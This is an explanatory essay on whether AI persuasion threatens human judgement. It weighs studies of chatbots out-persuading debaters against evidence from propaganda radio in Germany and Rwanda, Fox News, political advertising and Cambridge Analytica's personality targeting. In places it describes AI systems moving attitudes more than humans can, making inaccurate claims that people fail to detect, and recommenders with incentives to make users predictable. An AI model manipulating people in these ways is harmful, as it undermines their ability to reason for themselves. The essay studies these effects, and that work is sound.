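# Is machine persuasion a new kind of threat to human thought?

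## The question and how influence on belief is measured

Machine persuasion is the use of computer systems to change what people believe or do. It covers programs that choose which posts or advertisements a person sees. It also covers chatbots, which converse in text using a large language model, a model trained to predict and produce text.

The fear that skilled persuaders can take over the public's judgement is older than computers. *Persuasion*, a survey of the economic evidence (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), traces it to the mass advertising of the late nineteenth century and the propaganda campaigns of the early twentieth. Walter Lippmann wrote in 1922 that citizens were largely at the mercy of powerful persuaders. Edward Bernays defended propaganda in 1928 by arguing that even distorted messages often inform. When they wrote, no mass medium could adjust its message to each person's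 reactions. AI systems now can, and the question is whether they endanger human thought in a way that radio, television and targeted advertising did not.

### The argument for a new danger

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the worry runs as follows.

1. Some AI systems predict what a person will respond to, or argue in text, better than any person can.
2. These systems record how each user reacts and adjust what they show or write next.
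3. People cannot reliably detect this influence, or resist it once they have detected it.
4. Therefore human judgement faces a danger that older media did not pose.

Premise 1 combines two skills, prediction and argument, that are usually found in different systems. A program that ranks a social media feed predicts clicks but writes nothing, while a chatbot argues but may have no information about the user beyond the conversation. The evidence that AI systems can argue persuasively is now strong. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report experiments in which AI systems moved attitudes further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. The experiments tested typed conversations between strangers, not speech or existing relationships.

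Premise 3 combines three abilities: noticing an attempt to persuade, noticing that a statement is false, and resisting persuasion. In the same experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. This finding concerns only the second ability. The argument also relies on two unstated assumptions, that older media lacked these features and that a system that persuades people in an experiment also reaches people outside one.

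Several well-known writers have expressed versions of this worry. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, warned in *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018) that AI could diminish human competence over time by mastering "certain competencies" faster and more definitively than people. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization* (2023) that AI could refine its messages, become intimate with people and surround them with illusions they might never notice. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the World Economic Forum (2022) that nudging someone hundreds of times a day can change their beliefs a great deal. Kissinger's essay fits the numbered argument least well, since he wrote more about reliance on machines whose conclusions nobody can explain than about persuasion.

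Among the doubters, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier holds that persuasion is difficult and that alarm about new media rests on a mistaken belief that people are gullible. Sacha Altay, who studies misinformation, and Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, wrote in *Generative AI and elections* that the concerns were "overblown in light of the available evidence". In 2023 the three wrote in *Misinformation reloaded?* that nobody had yet shown AI-personalised content to be more persuasive. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Simon accepts that chatbots persuade, and thinks that getting anyone's attention is harder. He concedes much of premise 1 for conversation, so the disagreement is now mostly about reach, durability and what happens outside paid studies.

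### Terms

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. A neighbour who says in good faith that the polling station closes at eight, when it closes at ten, is spreading misinformation.

In the wide sense, persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communication. In the narrow sense, it works through reasons that the person can inspect and reject. A friend who recommends a heat pump and hands over her heating bills is persuading in the narrow sense, because the listener can check the figures and decide that his own house is different. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) call the narrow sense rational persuasion, and require the persuader's goals to be open and the listener to have room to reflect. DellaVigna and Gentzkow use the word in the wide sense,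 for any message from a sender with a possible interest in changing the receiver's behaviour. The choice of definition matters for the figures that follow, because they count a voter won by a trick the same as one won by an argument.

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses in their reasoning. An estate agent who invents a rival buyer to hurry a couple into signing is manipulating them. If they had just lost another flat, he could also manipulate them without lying, by telling them only true stories about buyers who waited too long. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) stresses that manipulation often hides the influencer's intentions. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish manipulation from coercion, which removes options by force, and from nudging, which rearranges options, as when a canteen puts fruit at eye level. They also distinguish the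 harm in the process, which occurs even when the attempt fails, from the harm in the outcome, which occurs only if the target ends up worse off.

This is more complicated for a program, which may have no intentions. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) therefore describes manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. We can apply the incentives axis to software without guessing whether it has a mind. If a recommender system scores better when its users become more predictable, it has an incentive to make them so, whatever its designers intended.

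A narrow superhuman system, such as a pocket calculator, is better than the best people at one task but not in general. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes a scale on which a system is competent at a task if it outperforms half of people, expert at 90 per cent, virtuoso at 99 per cent and superhuman if it outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, is superhuman at Go and not even competent at anything else. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes a clear trend from specialised systems, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, towards general-purpose ones. Chatbots are general-purpose systems that can do thousands of things, so when one out-argues every human opponent, "narrow" describes only its lead over people.

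A difference in degree is more of a feature that older media already had, as when a party prints a million leaflets instead of ten thousand. A difference in kind is a feature that older media lacked, or one that defeats the defences that worked against them. A doorstep canvasser differs in kind from a leaflet because she hears an objection and answers it. But canvassers are an old institution, so whether a chatbot differs in kind from older forms of persuasion depends largely on whether it is compared with a leaflet or a canvasser. Harari explicitly claims a difference in kind when he writes that the printing press and radio spread human ideas and never created any of their own. *Artificial Influence* (2023) also claims a difference in kind, that AI could "qualitatively alter" people's relationship to persuasion, although one of its grounds, personalised persuasion at scale, is partly a matter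 of degree.

### Experiments and their units

The basic tool is the randomised experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to a treated group, which receives the message, or a control group, which does not. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the message. Researchers cannot randomly assign past exposure to older media such as radio, so they often look for places where accidents of technology determined who was exposed in a way similar to random assignment.

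How to interpret a result depends on what the control group did. In their first study, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, had them chat with a persuader, and asked again. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic, so the comparison removes any effect of chatting itself or of answering the same question twice. Akbulut and colleagues instead gave their control group static information cards that already favoured one side. Their experiment measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, so a five-point shift is harder to achieve there than against a neutral chat.

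Results on such scales are reported in percentage points. If the treated group averages 55 and the control group 50, the effect is 5 points. Changes in shares of people are also measured in points, so a party whose vote rises from 50 to 52 per cent has gained 2 points, which is an increase of 4 per cent. A change in average attitude can't be converted into a change in the share of people who hold a view. An average shift of 5 points on an attitude scale could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot, and it could leave everyone on the side where they started.

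To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide the shift by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. On a question where the standard deviation is 25 points, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 standard deviations. If opinions are closer together, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the same shift is 0.5 standard deviations. So an effect can look large in this unit merely because people already held similar opinions.

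*The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* collects earlier results that are measured in different units and show how effects fade. Druckman and Nelson found that describing a bill in terms of special interests raised support for it by 0.71 on a seven-point scale, equivalent to about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Ten days later the effect was 0.41, but only about half of the participants had come back, too few to distinguish the later effect statistically from either zero or the original 0.71. Mutz and Reeves found that videos of uncivil political talk lowered trust by 0.44 standard deviations, a difference that was no longer statistically significant about a month later.

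A large shift on an attitude scale is also weak evidence about votes or donations. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI had sizable effects on what people did, but no evidence that these effects were correlated with its effects on attitudes. Supplying information changed opinions, but they found no evidence that it changed actions.

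### The persuasion rate

Economists who study the media mostly measure behaviour, and they face a problem that a laboratory avoids: many people in the treated group never receive the message. Their answer is the persuasion rate, which DellaVigna and Gentzkow use throughout their survey. Of the people who received a message and did not already agree, it estimates the share that the message changed:

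f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

Here y is the share of a group that takes the desired action, and e is the share exposed to the message. T and C stand for the treated and control groups, and y0 is the share who would have acted with no message.

In any group, a share y0 would act without the message. Of the remaining 1 − y0, a fraction e hears the message and a fraction f of those hearers changes, so the total share who act is y = y0 + e × f × (1 − y0). Writing this equation for each group, subtracting one from the other and solving for f gives the formula, with the 100 turning the fraction into a percentage.

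Suppose that 40 per cent of a treated town hears a broadcast and nobody in a control town does. Everyone votes, and the party that the broadcast favours wins 52 per cent in the first town and 50 per cent in the second. Then f = 0.02/0.40 × 1/0.50 = 0.10, or 10 per cent. If the treated town has 1,000 people, 400 hear the broadcast, and 200 of them would have voted for the party anyway. The party gains 20 votes, so the broadcast persuaded 20 of the other 200 listeners, which is also 10 per cent.

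Nobody in the control town heard the broadcast, so its 50 per cent directly measures y0. Researchers often don't know y0 and use yC instead, which is safe as long as few people in the control group heard the message or the effect is small.

A persuasion rate can be high even when the outcome changes little. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine reminders to vote that raise turnout by one percentage point. If only 10 per cent of the treated group received a reminder, and 80 per cent of people would have voted anyway, the reminders persuaded 0.01/(0.10 × 0.20), or 50 per cent, of the recipients who would not otherwise have voted. Before a 1998 election in New Haven, door-to-door canvassing raised turnout from 44.8 to 47.2 per cent, but the canvassers had contacted only 27 per cent of the treated households, so the persuasion rate was roughly 16 per cent. The rate for postcards with the same content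 was 1 per cent.

The derivation assumes that exposure is random and that f is the same for everybody, but people who choose to watch a partisan channel differ from those who avoid it. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2023) shows that the usual calculation does not, in general, recover the true rate for any particular group. DellaVigna and Gentzkow use a modified formula for vote shares, because a message can change whether people vote as well as whom they vote for.

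Chatbot experiments and media studies therefore measure different things. Researchers who pay people to talk to a chatbot set e close to 1. Suppose a chatbot persuades 10 per cent of the undecided or opposed people who talk to it, half the electorate is undecided or opposed, and 2 per cent of voters ever talk to it. The vote would then move by 0.1 percentage points. A broadcast that persuaded only 1 per cent of the same group but reached every voter would move it by 0.5 points.

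### Five questions for every case

A radio network, a ranked feed and a chatbot have little in common technically. Five questions make them comparable.

1. Who is reached? This is the e of the formula, together with how much attention people pay.
2. What does the system know about the person? The answer may be nothing, a postcode, a record of clicks, or what the user has just typed.
3. How does it adapt? A broadcaster may revise a programme after a season's ratings, and a chatbot revises its case after every reply. Premise 2 depends on this answer and on the one before it.
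4. How large is the effect, and how long does it last? An answer needs the unit, the comparison group and the date of the last measurement.
5. Who can see the message and answer it? An opponent can listen to a broadcast and reply to it in public the next day. Nobody but the user sees a private conversation with a chatbot, unless the user or the company shares it.

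## Radio and partisan television

Radio carried some of the most harmful propaganda of the twentieth century, but it is hard to say how much of the harm the broadcasts caused. Listeners choose their stations, and the owners of a station that broadcasts hatred will build its transmitter where they expect sympathetic listeners. The villages that can hear it might therefore have been more violent even without the broadcasts.

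### How reception reveals an effect

Economists get round this problem by looking for differences in reception that nobody chose. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance from the transmitter, and hills block it. Two villages in the same district might be at the same height and equally far from a transmitter, but only one can hear the station because the other is behind a ridge. The villagers have no other reason to differ on average, so if those who can hear the station behave differently across many such pairs, the broadcasts are the likely cause. Real villages rarely match this closely, so researchers use regression, a statistical method that lets them compare places with different reception while holding distance, altitude and other measured features constant.

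Cable television offers a similar natural experiment. American cable companies added new channels in different years, so two towns with similar politics could differ in whether they received a given channel. This variation is less random than the variation caused by a ridge, because a company may add a channel first where it expects demand. Researchers therefore check whether the towns that got the channel were moving in its political direction before it arrived.

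Both methods measure the effect of being able to receive a station, not of listening to it.

### German radio before and after January 1933

In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) used differences in signal strength to measure how radio affected support for the Nazis. Under the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, the government introduced political news favourable to itself, and Nazi support then grew more slowly in areas with access to radio. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the broadcasts turned pro-Nazi, and radio helped the Nazis in the campaign for the last competitive election, held on 5 March.

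Because the study compares areas within one country, something that affected all of Germany equally, such as the economic slump, can't alone explain the result. The reversal also suggests that radio had no political tendency of its own and benefited whoever controlled the content.

After the Nazis had established their rule, radio incited ordinary people to commit anti-Semitic acts and denounce Jews to the authorities. But even under a dictatorship, the effect of radio depended heavily on the listeners. Adena and colleagues found that the propaganda worked best where anti-Semitism had historically been high and backfired where it had been low.

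### RTLM and the Rwandan genocide

Extremists from the Hutu majority set up Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which broadcast in Rwanda from July 1993 until July 1994. In April 1994, after attackers shot down the president's plane, the extremists seized the government and RTLM in effect became the government's station. Its broadcasters called the Tutsi minority cockroaches, demanded their extermination and described the killing as self-defence. By late July, soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians had killed at least 500,000 Tutsis.

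In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated how much of the violence the station caused. He used radio engineers' software, the position and power of RTLM's two transmitters, and a digital map of Rwanda's hills to predict the signal in every square of 90 by 90 metres, and from this calculated the share of each village with usable reception. He measured participation from the records of the local courts set up after the genocide, which prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, mostly by militias, and about 433,000 for individual violence. He compared villages within the same commune, the administrative unit above the village, holding constant their distance from the transmitter, their altitude and how hilly they were.

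Full reception raised the number of people prosecuted in a village by 62 to 69 per cent compared with no reception. The national effect was much smaller, because the signal covered only part of the country. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes the participation of some 51,000 people to the station, about 10 per cent of the total. The share is 29 per cent for militia violence and 6.5 per cent for individual violence.

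Most of RTLM's effect on militia participation came through neighbouring villages. More people in a village joined militia attacks when more people within 10 kilometres could hear the station, whether or not the village itself had reception. By this estimate, the spillover added about 16,000 militia participants and direct reception added about 6,000. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that a small number of local leaders and young men took up the message and went round the surrounding hills recruiting others face to face. One killer said the enthusiasm of such outsiders was the toughest pressure he had faced.

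Two checks make it more likely that RTLM's content explains the result. Reception of the state station, Radio Rwanda, which was much less extreme, had no detectable effect on prosecutions. Court records are also an imperfect measure of participation, since some villages may have prosecuted more eagerly than others, so Yanagizawa-Drott looked at a household survey from 1999 and 2000 in which women reported how many of their children had died. Deaths were higher where RTLM reception was better, mainly among sons, which fits the killers' disproportionate targeting of males.

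The number of deaths the station caused is much less certain. If deaths were proportional to prosecutions, RTLM caused about 50,000, but Yanagizawa-Drott calls that assumption speculative. No one can calculate a persuasion rate from his data either, because no figures exist for how many people listened.

### Straus's objection

The political scientist Scott Straus argues in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* that most accounts greatly overstate RTLM's role. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations force in Rwanda, compared radio there to the voice of God. Straus thinks such descriptions assume that Rwandans heard orders and obeyed them, a view of media influence that decades of research on elections have discredited.

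Straus tested the popular account against the station's reach and the timing of the killing. The genocide was national, but most evidence suggested that RTLM's signal was not, and by United Nations figures fewer than one Rwandan in ten owned a radio. The timing did not fit well either. Straus compared the dates on which killing began in different communes with four guesses about where the station could be heard. Under the guess based on testimony at the trial of RTLM's founders, killing started early in most areas within range, but it started equally early in many areas outside it. The court listed only about ten cases in which the station named people or places that killers then attacked. Straus points out that even 200 such cases would be a tiny fraction of the violence.

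He also interviewed more than 200 perpetrators, and most said that radio was not the main reason they had joined in. People who have killed their neighbours are not reliable witnesses to their own motives, but they had good reason to blame the radio, which makes their answer more credible.

The two researchers disagree about some basic facts. A radio technician testified at the trial that the transmitter on Mount Muhe, in the west, was weaker than the 100-watt one in the capital, Kigali. Yanagizawa-Drott, using data from the government's broadcasting agency, puts the Muhe transmitter at 1,000 watts. If the technician was right, the map of reception overstates coverage in the west. *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, an article publicised by the American free-speech group FIRE, argues that being able to receive a station is a poor guide to whether people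 listened to it. That is a reason for caution about the mechanism, but it does not explain why neighbouring villages with and without a signal differed, or why the state station's signal made no difference.

Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott disagree less on the central question than they seem to. Straus compared when killing began across regions, while Yanagizawa-Drott compared how many people took part in neighbouring villages, so both sets of findings can be true. Straus's conclusion that a few people took their cue from the radio and then recruited others also fits the spillovers well. Straus also claims that the broadcasts mattered only because a campaign of violence was already under way. An estimate of the station's average effect cannot refute that claim. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* made this point about an early version of the economic study. In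 *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), Straus still credited the station with only "some marginal and conditional effects". If Yanagizawa-Drott is right, about nine-tenths of the participation would have happened without RTLM, but the remaining tenth is 51,000 people, which seems too many to call marginal.

### Fox News

Partisan television in a democracy has had much smaller effects. Fox News, a conservative American cable channel, launched in October 1996, and by the 2000 presidential election only some towns received it. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared how the vote changed between 1996 and 2000 across 9,256 towns. The Republican share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns where cable companies had added the channel. After controlling for the characteristics of the towns and their cable systems, they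 found no sign that the Fox towns had already been moving towards the Republicans.

"The Fox News Effect" puts the persuasion rate at 3 to 28 per cent of viewers. The range is wide mainly because nobody knew exactly how many people the channel had reached. Suppose that Fox raised the Republican share of the vote by 0.5 points and that half of its viewers would have voted Republican anyway. If the channel reached 15 per cent of a town, it persuaded about 7 per cent of the other half of its audience. If it reached only 5 per cent, it persuaded 20 per cent of that half. The effect on the election is better established, and was less than one point. An effect of that size can still matter in a close election, such as the one in 2000, when George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

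*Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* reports a later experiment that gives a better idea of what regular viewing does. In September 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited regular Fox viewers and paid a random group of them $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours a week of CNN, a rival channel. After a month, those paid to watch CNN were about 5 percentage points more likely than the others to believe that people can suffer long-lasting effects from Covid, and about 6 points more likely to think that many other countries had controlled the virus better than the United States.

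Broockman and Kalla concluded that part of a partisan channel's influence comes from what it leaves out. Many Fox viewers had never seen CNN's reports on these subjects, rather than having seen and rejected them. Most of the viewers went back to Fox when the payments stopped, and the effects had largely faded two months later. CNN had been available to them all along, so a rival channel corrects little if people do not watch it.

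### Advertisements and campaign contact

Ordinary campaigning has even less effect. Kalla and Broockman, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), combined 40 field experiments on canvassing, telephone calls, post and advertising with nine new ones of their own. Their best estimate is that these methods have, on average, zero effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election. Contact early in a campaign sometimes changed opinions, but the change had usually disappeared by election day. They found larger effects in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where people cannot use party labels to decide how to vote. The zero estimate is compatible with the New Haven experiment, in which canvassers raised turnout, because getting a supporter to the polls is easier than converting an opponent.

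*The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (2020), by Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck, reports 59 experiments on television advertisements run during the 2016 presidential campaign. About 34,000 people watched either political advertisements or an unrelated commercial and then answered questions. On average, a political advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 on a five-point scale, or a little over 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100, and voting intentions by about 0.7 percentage points. Attack advertisements were about as effective as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly.

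The figure for advertisements is close to the figure for Fox News, but the Fox figure is an average over whole towns, where most people did not watch the channel. The advertisement figure covers only people who had just seen an advertisement, and does not measure how many of them would still feel the same on election day.

These results also come from campaigns in which both sides had money and airtime. They measure the effect of one more advertisement on voters who have already heard from both candidates, often for months. We can't infer from them what would happen if only one side could speak, so small effects in American elections are compatible with large ones in Germany and Rwanda.

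### Conditions for great harm

Four conditions were present in both the German and Rwandan cases. With only two cases to compare, nobody can say how much each condition contributed, but there is some evidence on each.

The first is a monopoly, or near monopoly, of the channel. Radio was the only source of news for most Rwandans. On the morning after the president's death, Radio Rwanda apparently played only classical music while RTLM reported what was happening. Straus notes, however, that Rwandans could also pick up the BBC, Voice of America and the rebels' own station. The country also had at least 30 independent newspapers, but many people in the countryside could not read them. Yanagizawa-Drott found that RTLM's effect was about half as large where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was 6 percentage points higher. He suggests that education gave people access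 to less extreme sources, although it may also have made them more critical of what they heard.

A receptive audience also mattered. The clearest evidence is the contrast between places in Germany with strong and weak traditions of anti-Semitism. In Rwanda there had been decades of ethnic violence, schools had taught a version of history built on ethnic stereotypes, and a civil war had made the claim of self-defence sound plausible.

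The evidence on repetition is more indirect. RTLM kept broadcasting throughout the genocide, and the court that convicted its founders described the message as relentless. But neither study varied how often people heard the propaganda. Yanagizawa-Drott observed how much of each village had reception. Militia violence did not increase with coverage at low levels, but it rose sharply where coverage was high. One explanation is that people were more willing to join an attack when they knew their neighbours had heard the same call, although the estimates are too imprecise to show whether this is right.

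State power was probably the main difference between RTLM and a partisan channel such as Fox. RTLM told its listeners that the government wanted Tutsis dead and would not punish those who killed them or took their property. It also told them that Hutus who refused to help were accomplices of the enemy. This was a credible threat, because soldiers and militias were killing thousands of Hutus who opposed the campaign. A listener could therefore join in without coming to hate anyone. Some of the effect that statistical studies attribute to propaganda came from listeners learning, from a reliable source, what the people with guns would reward and punish.

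The broadcasters did not need superior intelligence to do this. They knew little about individual listeners and could not tailor their messages to each one. A machine that argues better than any person might add to the danger, but propagandists have done enormous damage with crude messages when they controlled the channel and had the state's support.

### Broadcasting and the five questions

Broadcasting can reach much of a population at once, but seldom all of it. In the communes that Yanagizawa-Drott studied, an average of 34 per cent of households owned a radio in 1991. That is well above the figure Straus cites for individuals, and people could listen together. Audiences can also tune out, and those who stay often agree already.

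A broadcaster knows its audience only as a group. It may know that a region is mostly Hutu or mostly conservative, but not what a particular listener fears or doubts. It can adapt its message only for everyone at once. RTLM could name a new target on air, but every listener heard the same name.

The size of the effect ranges from about zero for campaign contact in American general elections to a tenth of the participation in a genocide. It is less clear how long the effect lasts. The effects of watching CNN for a month had mostly disappeared after two months, but even a short-lived effect has permanent consequences if it leads someone to vote or kill.

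Opponents and outsiders can hear a broadcast too, but they cannot always answer it. Dallaire urged foreign governments to jam RTLM. The US Department of Defense estimated that this would cost about 4 million dollars, and the State Department decided against it, partly out of concern for Rwanda's sovereignty and for free speech. Inside Rwanda, anyone who wanted to rebut RTLM publicly needed a transmitter or a printing press and an audience that could receive the message, and risked being murdered. In the United States in 2000, critics of Fox could respond on another channel the same evening.

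## Cambridge Analytica and targeting by personality

Unlike broadcasters, data companies in the 2010s could collect hundreds of facts about each voter. In 2018 a scandal broke over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had bought personality predictions derived from the Facebook data of tens of millions of people. It was the first case to cause widespread fear that machines could judge people's personalities better than other people can. There is good evidence that computers can predict personality from online behaviour, but weaker evidence that these predictions make it much easier to change people's minds.

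### From Likes to personality scores

The targeting drew on Facebook Likes, which users click to show approval of a page about, say, a band or a politician. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) showed that Likes alone could be used to predict religion, political views, drug use and personality traits, among other things.

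The method starts with a table in which each row is a user, each column is a Facebook page, and each cell is 1 if the user liked the page and 0 if not. Almost every cell is 0, because each user likes only a tiny fraction of the pages. A model with a separate weight for every page would mostly fit coincidences. The method therefore uses dimensionality reduction, which replaces pages that the same people tend to like with a much smaller number of summary dimensions.

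The users have also answered a personality questionnaire. Researchers use regression to find the weights that best turn the dimensions into a questionnaire score, for example for extraversion, the extent to which someone seeks company and excitement:

predicted extraversion = b0 + b1d1 + b2d2 + … + bkdk

Here d1 to dk are the user's positions on the k dimensions, and b0 to bk are the weights. Once researchers have the weights, they can apply the formula to anyone whose Likes they can see, including people who never took the questionnaire. They don't need a theory of why certain Likes go with certain traits. If fans of the science-fiction series *Stargate* tend to score as introverts on the questionnaire, liking *Stargate* lowers the predicted extraversion.

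### Computers against friends and spouses

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared predictions of volunteers' personalities from their Facebook Likes with judgements by people who knew them. The 86,220 volunteers had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. The computer's predictions correlated with the volunteers' own answers at 0.56, while Facebook friends' judgements correlated at 0.49, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

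According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the computer needed 10 Likes to judge personality more accurately than a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or roommate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling, and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes, enough for the computer to beat a parent or sibling but not a spouse.

The computer's judgements were also better than the friends' at predicting substance use, political attitudes and physical health, which matters because a questionnaire may measure only how people see themselves. For some outcomes, the computer's judgements were better predictors than the volunteers' ratings of themselves. With enough Likes, the model comes close to being superhuman at the narrow task of judging personality.

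Even so, the computer's errors are large. Suppose scores on a trait have a standard deviation of 10 points. Someone who knows nothing about a person and guesses the average will typically be wrong by 10 points. A judgement with correlation r reduces the typical error to 10 × √(1 − r²), which is 8.7 points for the friends and 8.3 for the computer. The computer's typical error is less than half a point smaller than the friends', and both are much closer to 10 points than to zero.

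Political attitudes are easier to predict than personality. *Toward Psychoinformatics* reports that the 2013 model predicted them correctly in more than 80 per cent of cases, but its correlations for the five main personality traits were only 0.29 to 0.43.

### What Cambridge Analytica did

The most detailed account of the company's methods comes from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which opened an investigation in 2017 and seized computers under warrant. Its final letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020) describes how the company got its data from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic who had built a Facebook app with a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used the app. At the time, Facebook let apps also collect data about their users' friends, unless the friends had blocked this in their settings. Facebook estimated that the app reached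 up to 87 million people in this way.

In June 2014 Kogan's company agreed to sell the data, or scores derived from it, to SCL Elections, the parent of Cambridge Analytica. The two firms matched the Facebook records to American voter files by name, date of birth and location, eventually covering about 30 million registered voters. A voter's entry could then show a predicted party, a score for how often she voted and a personality profile next to her address and shopping data. Algorithms grouped similar voters so that a campaign could target them with advertisements.

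SCL's marketing material claimed "over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans". The ICO thought this was probably an exaggeration. Its investigators found evidence of voter files with about 50 data points on each of 160 million people, consumer files with 500 on 160 million and 3,000 on 100 million, and Facebook Likes data with 570 on 30 million. The personality inventories contained 10 data points on 30 million people. This list is incomplete, but a voter who appeared in all of these files would have had only a little over 4,100 data points.

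Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, found no proprietary technology behind Cambridge Analytica's claims. The company mostly used free, widely available software to test standard models and keep the most accurate. She thought the predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data hadn't been used to train the models. Some of the company's staff also doubted the predictions' accuracy and worried about its leaders' public statements.

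Denham also found that the company had taken no part in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, beyond some early enquiries. The data Kogan had supplied could not have been used there because it concerned American voters. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) criticised supporters of Brexit for presenting Denham's letter, which was limited in scope, as clearing everyone of wrongdoing. The letter did not clear everyone. The ICO had fined Facebook £500,000 and successfully prosecuted SCL for ignoring an enforcement notice, and SCL's director, Alexander Nix, is barred from running a company for seven years. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission approved a $5 billion fine on Facebook, according to Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica Not Involved In Brexit Vote, Watchdog Concludes*.

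None of this shows whether the advertisements worked, because the investigators were examining how the company had processed personal data and whether others could do the same. They suspected that campaigns had used some of Kogan's data in the 2016 US presidential election, but after going through 700 terabytes of material they could not determine which data had gone into which campaign. Even with search warrants, the regulator could not reconstruct who had seen what and why, whereas an opponent of RTLM or Fox News could at least hear what the station broadcast.

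### From predicting to persuading

A simple model shows why better prediction may add little persuasion. Suppose that half of an audience is introverted and half extraverted, and that a campaign has one advertisement for each group. People respond with probability m to the advertisement that suits them and with probability n to the other one. If the campaign guesses each person's type correctly with probability p, the average response is pm + (1 − p)n. Showing the advertisements at random would give (m + n)/2. Subtracting gives the gain from targeting:

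gain = (p − ½)(m − n)

Better prediction of personality gives more people the message that suits them, but it doesn't change how much difference a suitable message makes. Suppose 12 per cent of people respond to a message that suits their personality and 8 per cent to one that doesn't. Random delivery, which gives half of people the suitable message, would get a response from 10 per cent. Targeting with 70 per cent accuracy would raise that to 10.8 per cent, and perfect targeting to 12 per cent. A single advertisement that got a response from 11 per cent of everybody would do better than the targeting with 70 per cent accuracy.

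In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues used real Facebook advertisements to try to measure the effect of matching advertisements to personality. Advertisers could not select users by personality, but they could select users who liked particular pages, so the researchers chose pages whose fans scored unusually high or low on a trait. In the first study, they advertised a British beauty retailer to women. They designed some advertisements for extraverts and others for introverts, and showed both kinds to both audiences.

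The campaign reached about 3.1 million people and produced 390 purchases. Women shown an advertisement that matched their supposed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as those shown a mismatched one. Purchases rose from about 10 to about 15 per 100,000 people reached, or some 84 extra purchases among nearly 1.6 million people. Matching had no effect on clicks.

The figure of 1.54 also compares the right advertisement with the wrong one. A sensible advertiser without personality data would instead test both and show everyone the better one. In this study that was the introverts' advertisement, which brought in about 16 purchases per 100,000 introverts and 11 per 100,000 extraverts. If the two audiences had been the same size, showing it to everyone would have brought in 13.6 purchases per 100,000, against 15.1 with matching. The gain from knowing personality then falls from 54 per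 cent to 11 per cent, and with so few purchases a gap that small could be chance.

The second study advertised a crossword app and matched the advertisements to people's openness to experience, a preference for novelty over convention. Matching multiplied installations by 1.31, but almost all of the increase came from people low in openness. People high in openness installed the app about as often after seeing either advertisement, so showing everyone the one designed for people low in openness would have worked about as well as matching.

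In their third study, Matz and colleagues did compare a tailored message with a company's standard one. Both advertised a puzzle game whose players tended to be introverts. The standard advertisement promised intense action, and the tailored one suggested winding down with a puzzle after a hard day. The game was installed by 0.32 per cent of the people reached by the standard advertisement and 0.37 per cent of those reached by the tailored one.

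Matz and colleagues regard their estimates as conservative, because they inferred each person's personality from a single Like and a full history would allow better guesses. They also note that the guesses can become less accurate over time. Liking *Game of Thrones* may have indicated introversion when the series began, but less so once it was widely watched. Kosinski told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that psychological targeting is an effective tool of digital mass persuasion, which seems a stronger conclusion than these numbers support.

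Eckles, Gordon and Johnson raised a more basic objection in 2018, which was that the experiments did not randomly assign users to advertisements. Facebook's system shows an advertisement to the people it predicts will respond, and the same person could see several versions. Within the audience of extraverts, the system might have shown the extraverts' advertisement and the introverts' advertisement to different women. The difference in purchases would then partly reflect who saw each advertisement.

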